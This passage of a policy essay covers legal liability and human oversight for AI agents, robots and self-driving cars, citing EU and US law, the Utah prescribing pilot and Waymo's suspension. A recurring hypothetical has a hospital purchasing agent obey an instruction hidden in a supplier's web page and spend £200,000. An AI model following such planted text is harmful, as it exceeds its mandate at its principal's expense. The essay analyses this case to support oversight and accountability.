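Breaking these duties can lead to a fine, but the Act does not provide compensation for the injured packer. If the warehouse were in the EU, the packer might be able to claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The packer would have to show damage, a defect and a link between them, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the packer has shown that it is likely. The developer also remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control, so it could not avoid liability by arguing that the arm became faster only after the sale.

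Where several companies are liable under the directive, the packer can claim the whole sum from any of them without proving each company's share, and the companies divide it among themselves afterwards. The developer can still escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though member states may remove that defence in some circumstances. The defence could exclude a case like Tom's. The directive does not cover a deployer that only used the arm badly. National negligence and workplace law cover that, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025.

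Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a car to be authorised as self-driving if it is safe enough, by a standard based on careful and competent human drivers. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for its driving. The user-in-charge loses this immunity if the car signals them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. A company can commit an offence by giving the regulator false safety information or withholding safety information.

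The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. It will remove the crumple zone for owners of authorised cars. It would not have helped Vasquez, because a test car that still depends on its safety driver is not authorised. It also will not protect someone using a driver-assistance system that requires them to watch the road.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. A hospital therefore cannot defend itself by blaming its AI purchasing agent, but it can still blame the agent's developer. The law assigns no duty and leaves the court to divide responsibility.

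UK regulators have reached much the same position without new legislation. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026 (Cooley, 2026). The guidance states that businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. On 30 October, the CMA and the regulators of finance, data protection and communications published a joint statement through their shared forum, the DRCF. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) outlines how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for a consumer instead of a business. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published a follow-up letter to ministers setting out what the regulators expect from firms that sell such agents.

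Eight days later Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK, and the CMA (2026) repeated that consumer law applies to it. What Meta tells customers about Muse must be clear and not misleading, and its terms must be fair. The comparison with an employee works less well here. A shop is responsible if its own chatbot misquotes a price, but when a customer's agent orders the wrong size from a shop that did nothing wrong, fairness between Meta and the customer does not determine whether the shop must take the goods back.

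The chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, also prefers existing law. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson accused companies of describing agents as if they were people in order to escape liability. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes Ferguson's argument that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks, "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson also said that audit trails show what really happened. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will in effect need records of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits applied, the same details that a good mandate contains.

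A chair's remarks are not a legal ruling, and they fit some areas of law better than others. The law professor Paul Ohm, in evidence to the US Senate reported by Zweifel-Keegan, agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators but warned that hacking laws are badly suited to them. The main federal hacking statute applies only when someone accesses a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, prosecutors may be unable to show intent.

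### Two cases with different divisions

In April 2019, George McGee dropped a phone while driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

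Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible, since McGee was pressing the accelerator and had a duty to watch the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for. The verdict shows that a jury can give most of the blame to an inattentive driver and still hold the manufacturer partly responsible for making inattention more likely. No jury was asked to divide the blame between Vasquez and Uber.

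How much a victim recovers depends on the rule for paying as well as the percentages. In Florida each defendant generally pays only its own share, so the victim bears the loss if the driver, McGee, cannot pay his 67%. If the EU's new directive had applied and a court had found the car defective, Tesla could have owed the full compensation and would have had to recover any contribution from McGee. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the award in this case.

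In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website correctly stated that the airline would not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal took to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. It awarded Moffatt damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

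Air Canada therefore bore the whole loss, and Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot. If a supplier was at fault, the airline could pursue that supplier under their contract. This arrangement is sensible for a customer with a small claim, and it matches the CMA's guidance. However, the decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

### When a deployer adapts the developer's model

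Air Canada's arrangement depends on the deployer being able to recover money from whoever was at fault. That is much less certain when the deployer has changed the product. Suppose the hospital builds its purchasing agent on a general-purpose model, trains it further on old orders, and connects it to the payment system. The agent then obeys an instruction hidden in a supplier's web page and spends £200,000. The hospital blames the model, while its developer blames the hospital's changes. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, identifies the gaps in liability as most serious for model developers.

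The argument for holding developers liable is that they are best placed to fix the problem. Only the developer knows how it trained the model, and one correction reaches every customer. If 1,000 deployers each spend £5,000 looking for the same weakness, they spend £5 million on a search that the developer might do once for £500,000. Developers also sell their models for customers to adapt, so they can predict some of the resulting harm. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer uses harmless data. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, wants existing laws enforced against AI companies over products that the headline of Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) calls dangerous.

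Ferguson, who succeeded Khan as chair in January 2025, has argued much of the opposing case. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson argued that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's powers and would discourage innovation. The FTC cancelled the order against Rytr in 2025. A developer also cannot know that a hospital will let its agent spend £200,000 without approval, whereas the hospital can prevent such spending by setting a limit. If developers had to pay for every such loss, deployers would have less reason to set limits, and developers might refuse to serve hospitals at all.

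Existing rules assign responsibility according to how much a company changes a system. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must still give the new one the information and help it needs, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out such a use. The Product Liability Directive similarly treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. But it also makes the maker of a defective component liable, so a developer whose model was defective from the start cannot escape liability merely because another company built something around it.

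That is roughly the right division, though applying it requires evidence about which change caused the harm. The developer's share of responsibility is easier to justify when it hosts the model, because it can update the model, watch for misuse and withdraw access. A developer that has publicly released a model's weights can no longer do any of this, but it can still answer for what it knew and failed to disclose at release.

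Contracts can change this division. If the hospital paid £5,000 for the model and the contract caps the developer's liability at that amount, the hospital bears at least £195,000 of the loss, even if the model caused all of it. The cap does not normally bind an injured outsider, who never signed the contract. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a single hospital probably cannot.

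The hospital can improve its position by keeping the web page, the agent's logs and the exact version of the model, then running the same case on the original model and its adapted version. If the original follows the hidden instruction in 30 runs out of 100 and the adapted version in 32, the weakness was almost certainly there when the hospital bought the model. If the figures are 1 and 32, the hospital's training is the more likely cause. In either case, the hospital still has to explain why an agent that could be fooled had access to £200,000. The test requires the original model, so a buyer should have the developer agree to keep it available for as long as someone could bring a claim.

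## Watching the machine in use, and widening or withdrawing its authority

The logs might help the hospital recover its £200,000, but its managers could also have used them before the loss to discover that the purchasing agent had begun to obey text on suppliers' web pages. A deployer that checks such records while a machine is in use can extend or cut back the machine's authority as the evidence warrants.

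### Utah's staged pilot

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported on 5 October that Utah had approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone, and the system picks from a short list of creams and gels. It is not allowed to prescribe tablets, and it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

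The signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), works much like a mandate. It limits the company to the services in a written proposal, expires after twelve months, and allows changes to the proposal only if every party signs them. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

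Within those limits, the system's authority grows in three stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly reviews in the third, as does the company's announcement, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes daily and then weekly reviews. The table uses the state's schedule, and its last two columns apply the 3/n rule, assuming one prescription per patient.

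| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Error rate a clean record leaves possible | If they notice only half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two must approve each prescription | 3% | 6% |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews at least 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Depends on volume | Twice as high |

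Having two physicians in the first stage helps. If each notices half the errors, independently of the other, together they notice three quarters, and the 6% falls to 4%.

In the second stage, a patient may use the wrong cream for a week before a physician looks at the case. If the true error rate were 3%, which is possible even if no errors were found in the first stage, about 15 of the 500 patients would get a wrong prescription. That is tolerable for acne cream, which people can stop using, but would not be tolerable for a blood thinner.

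According to ABC News, the system moves up a stage if physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions, no serious adverse event occurs, and the state approves in writing. A 95% threshold is a coarse test over 100 cases. A system with a true agreement rate of 93% would still pass about 29% of the time. Nolla reports more than 96% agreement in earlier cases, and a system at exactly 96% would fail by chance about 21% of the time. The physicians also see the AI's choice before giving their own opinion, which probably raises agreement.

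Utah has corrected a weakness in how it counts cases before reducing supervision. Its earlier pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions, originally moved to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. If those had been split equally among ten groups of drugs, each group would have had only 25 cases. Even with no errors in those cases, the true error rate in any group could still have been as high as 11%. Each group now needs 250 prescriptions, which lowers that limit to 1.2%.

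### How quickly a sample reveals a decline

Suppose the acne system reaches the third stage with an error rate of 0.5%, and an update then raises it to 2%. A physician who checks 20 prescriptions a week and notices every error would find one about every ten weeks at the old rate and one about every two and a half weeks at the new rate. A single error is therefore weak evidence that the rate has risen, and the company has to decide how many errors should trigger an alarm.

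| Alarm rule | Chance of a false alarm at 0.5% | Chance of an alarm at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 error in a week's 20 cases | 10% | 33% |
| 4 errors in 13 weeks (260 cases) | 4% | 76% |
| 5 errors in 20 weeks (400 cases) | 5% | 90% |

The first rule usually triggers within a month, but raises about five false alarms a year. A company that wants reasonable confidence has to wait three to five months. If 20 cases are a tenth of the total, the system writes 2,600 prescriptions in 13 weeks, and 52 of them are wrong instead of 13. If the physician notices only half the errors, getting the same confidence takes twice as long.

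The number of prescriptions the system writes matters more than the percentage reviewed. If it wrote 200 a month instead of 200 a week, a 10% monthly sample would take 13 months to reach 260 cases, longer than the pilot. A small service should therefore review every prescription.

The separate review of escalations and side effects will catch some errors sooner, but only those that somebody notices. A patient whose cream is too weak may give up without reporting it. The state also wants companies to treat a referral to a physician as the system working correctly, and says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring less. This is sensible, because a target for fewer referrals would reward a system for not referring uncertain cases.

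Robots have an advantage here because engineers can measure many of their functions instead of counting failures. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot stops in 70 centimetres on average, and individual stops vary by about 3 centimetres. The average of 20 stops then varies by less than 1 centimetre. If worn brakes add 3 centimetres to the stopping distance, one week's sample will show the change clearly, long before the robot hits anyone.

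### Records that explain a decision

An error count can show that something has changed but not why. If the purchasing agent orders 10,000 boxes of gloves, an investigator needs five kinds of record to reconstruct the decision.

| Record | For the glove order | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The stock count and every web page the agent read | Did the agent have false information? |
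| Mandate in force | That day's spending limit and expiry date | Was the order allowed? |
| Alternatives considered | Other quantities and suppliers the software compared | Was a better choice available? |
| Human interventions | Who approved or changed the order, and what they saw | Could a person have stopped it? |
| Software version | The model, instructions, tools and stored memory | Can anyone rerun the case? |

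The alternatives an agent considered are the hardest thing to record when it is built on a language model. A rule-based planner can list the options it compared. A language model may write out its reasoning, but Pan and colleagues warn that the written steps can differ from the process that produced the answer, even when the answer is right. An investigator should therefore treat the written steps as a clue and rely more on what the agent read and did.

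The record of the person's part also needs more than a name and a time. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording "delegation traces", which cover how much of the task the person handed over, what they checked afterwards and how they took control back. Such a trace would show whether a buyer opened the stock figures or clicked "approve" after two seconds. Chiatti and colleagues have not yet built or tested the method, and workers may reasonably object to an employer timing every click.

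Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store what the robot sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could work out why the robot acted as it did. IEEE 7001, an engineering standard from 2021, sets graded levels of transparency for several groups, including accident investigators.

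Cars have more specific rules. UN Regulation 160 covers recorders that store data such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. UN Regulation 157, for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, requires a log of when the system was on, when it prompted the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These records help show whether the person or the system was driving. They would not have shown that Uber's software kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg. Investigators learned that from the company's much more detailed logs.

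### Detail and privacy

Detailed records can expose the people in them. To limit this, EU rules require crash recorders in cars to overwrite their data continuously, and forbid them to store anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner. The hospital's robot could likewise hold the latest 30 seconds of corridor video and save it only after a hard stop or a collision.

That works for sudden accidents, but a wrong prescription may come to light only months later. The agreement with Nolla lets outside auditors receive individual patients' records only after the company has removed identifying details, which is easy for a questionnaire but hard for a photo of a face. An auditor who sees only "moderate acne, cream prescribed" can check that the cream suits moderate acne, but not that the patient had it. A physician bound by confidentiality could check the images for a random sample of cases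 on the company's own systems and report the results to the auditors.

### Triggers, and who may pull them

Before an organisation comes to depend on a machine, it should decide what will make it withdraw the machine's authority. Once it depends on the machine, its managers have reasons to explain away each incident. Utah has set such a trigger in advance for autonomous prescribing. A company must report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours, which immediately pauses autonomous prescribing and puts physicians back in charge of every case.

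The power to withdraw authority in Utah's pilots is spread among several parties.

| Party | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|
| Patient | Their own case, by asking for a physician |
| Pharmacist, in the renewal pilots | One prescription, by referring it to a physician |
| State | The whole agreement, at any time and for any reason |
| Medical Licensing Board | Nothing directly, though it can advise the state |

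The last row mattered in April 2026, when the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot. One of its objections was how late it had learned of the agreement. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that 11 of the 14 members had signed, and defended the safeguards. The pilot continued. The state has since let a working group from the board help review new proposals.

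Both sides have interests that could affect their judgement: the state's AI office has a duty to foster innovation as well as to protect the public, and physicians have an income to protect. This is a good reason for an outside evaluation. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* criticised the Doctronic pilot for lacking one. The state now says that independent auditors review decision logs and test the safeguards, and that outside evaluators will also vet new proposals.

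The hospital could restrict its robots more tightly as problems became more serious. Any robot that came into contact with a person would stop, and the whole fleet would run at half speed after two late stops in a week. If a fault came back after engineers had declared it fixed, every robot would stop working until someone outside the robotics team had reviewed the evidence. Any nurse could stop an individual robot, but only a named safety officer who is not responsible for delivery times could restart the fleet.

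### Waymo's freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Waymo's authority to run driverless cars on the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

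The DMV called the cars' repeated entry into closures an imminent hazard because workers and equipment are inside them. It had already restricted Waymo once, after similar incidents on 18 May, but the cars entered closures again despite the company's corrective steps.

The order applied only in California, contrary to the Technopolis headline. Waymo itself stopped its freeway rides elsewhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists the five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) adds that testing with trained specialists would continue.

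| Activity | Regulator | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides and tests on California freeways | Barred them | Complied |
| Freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin | Had no authority | Paused them voluntarily |
| Rides on city streets | Left them alone | Continued |
| Testing with trained specialists | Left it alone | Continued |

The voluntary pause made sense because a fault in shared software could affect vehicles in other states too. It also shows the limit of a state regulator's power, since riders in Phoenix depended on the company's own decision.

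Leaving the city streets open is harder to justify, because streets have roadworks too. It is partly justified by the lower speeds there. A car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25, and travels more than twice as far while its software interprets the cones. Waymo's good crash record also covers only streets, so it isn't evidence about safety on freeways.

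The DMV acted on where the cars drove, without waiting for one to hit a worker. This was right because deaths are far too rare to guide a decision that has to be made within weeks.

The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. After one failed correction, a description of the new software should not be enough. Suppose the cars had been entering one in every 50 closures they met. To show with 95% confidence that the new software does better, they would have to meet about 150 closures without entering any. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 would take about 300. Specialists sitting in the driver's seat can collect that evidence. Waymo would also have to publish how many closures the cars met, or nobody outside the company could judge the result.

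### Updates as new delegations

Waymo's correction will itself be an update, and a deployer should treat any update as a new delegation. Pan and colleagues also apply their retesting rule to changes in an agent's instructions, policies and workflow. If a system retrains itself, they would count each change it keeps as a new version that needs its own checks.

If Nolla replaced its model after 600 patients, it could run the recorded cases through the new version and compare the answers with the ones physicians had accepted. Physicians would need to review only the cases where the two differed. At three minutes each, 12 such cases would take 36 minutes, compared with 30 hours for all 600. A short return to advance approval would then test the new version on new patients, and 60 clean cases would bring the limit to 5%.

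Replay works less well for robots. If a new version of the delivery robot's software turns left where the old one turned right, the recording does not show what the robot's camera would have seen next. The hospital would have to test the new version in a simulator, or run the robot slowly with a technician beside it.

### When people can no longer do the work

A trigger is useful only if someone can take over the work. Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they do not use, and there is now some evidence of this in medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. When working without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before it was introduced, but in only 22.4%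 in the three months after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. But if the loss of skill is real, a hospital that switched off the AI would provide worse care than it did before buying it.

Staff numbers are a more immediate problem. If the acne system writes 200 prescriptions a week and each review takes three minutes, reviewing a 10% sample takes a physician one hour a week, and returning to full review would take ten. A company that employs a physician for one hour a week cannot return to full review, so its only real option is to stop prescribing. That is acceptable for acne because patients can go elsewhere. A hospital that has dismissed its porters does not have that option when its robots fail, so its managers will hesitate to stop them.

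The hospital should therefore subtract the cost of keeping a fallback when it works out what the robots save. If porters make a tenth of the deliveries by hand and take over completely for one day every few months, they will still know the routes, and managers will find out how many people they would need if the robots were withdrawn.

### Reporting incidents

A hospital can protect others by reporting what went wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports on such models within 72 hours. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, once the postponed parts of the AI Act apply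 to them.

These laws leave out many failures. The American ones cover only the largest developers and the most serious events, so nobody would have to report a purchasing agent that spent £200,000 after following instructions on a web page. Rules that cover only crashes would also miss a car that drives through a construction closure without hitting anything, even though such near misses are more common than injuries and reveal the fault just as well.

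Pan and colleagues also want reporting standards to require a measure of use, such as hours of work or the number of times an agent used a tool. Suppose one purchasing agent has 12 reported failures in 1.2 million orders, and another has 3 in 30,000. The second has a quarter as many reports, but its reported failure rate per order is ten times as high.

A supervisor who expects to be blamed for stopping a machine too late has good reason not to report it. Since 1976, aviation has dealt with this through a confidential reporting system run by NASA, in which pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes gain some protection from penalties. A hospital could offer its technicians similar protection, while still disciplining anyone who hides an injury or deletes a log.
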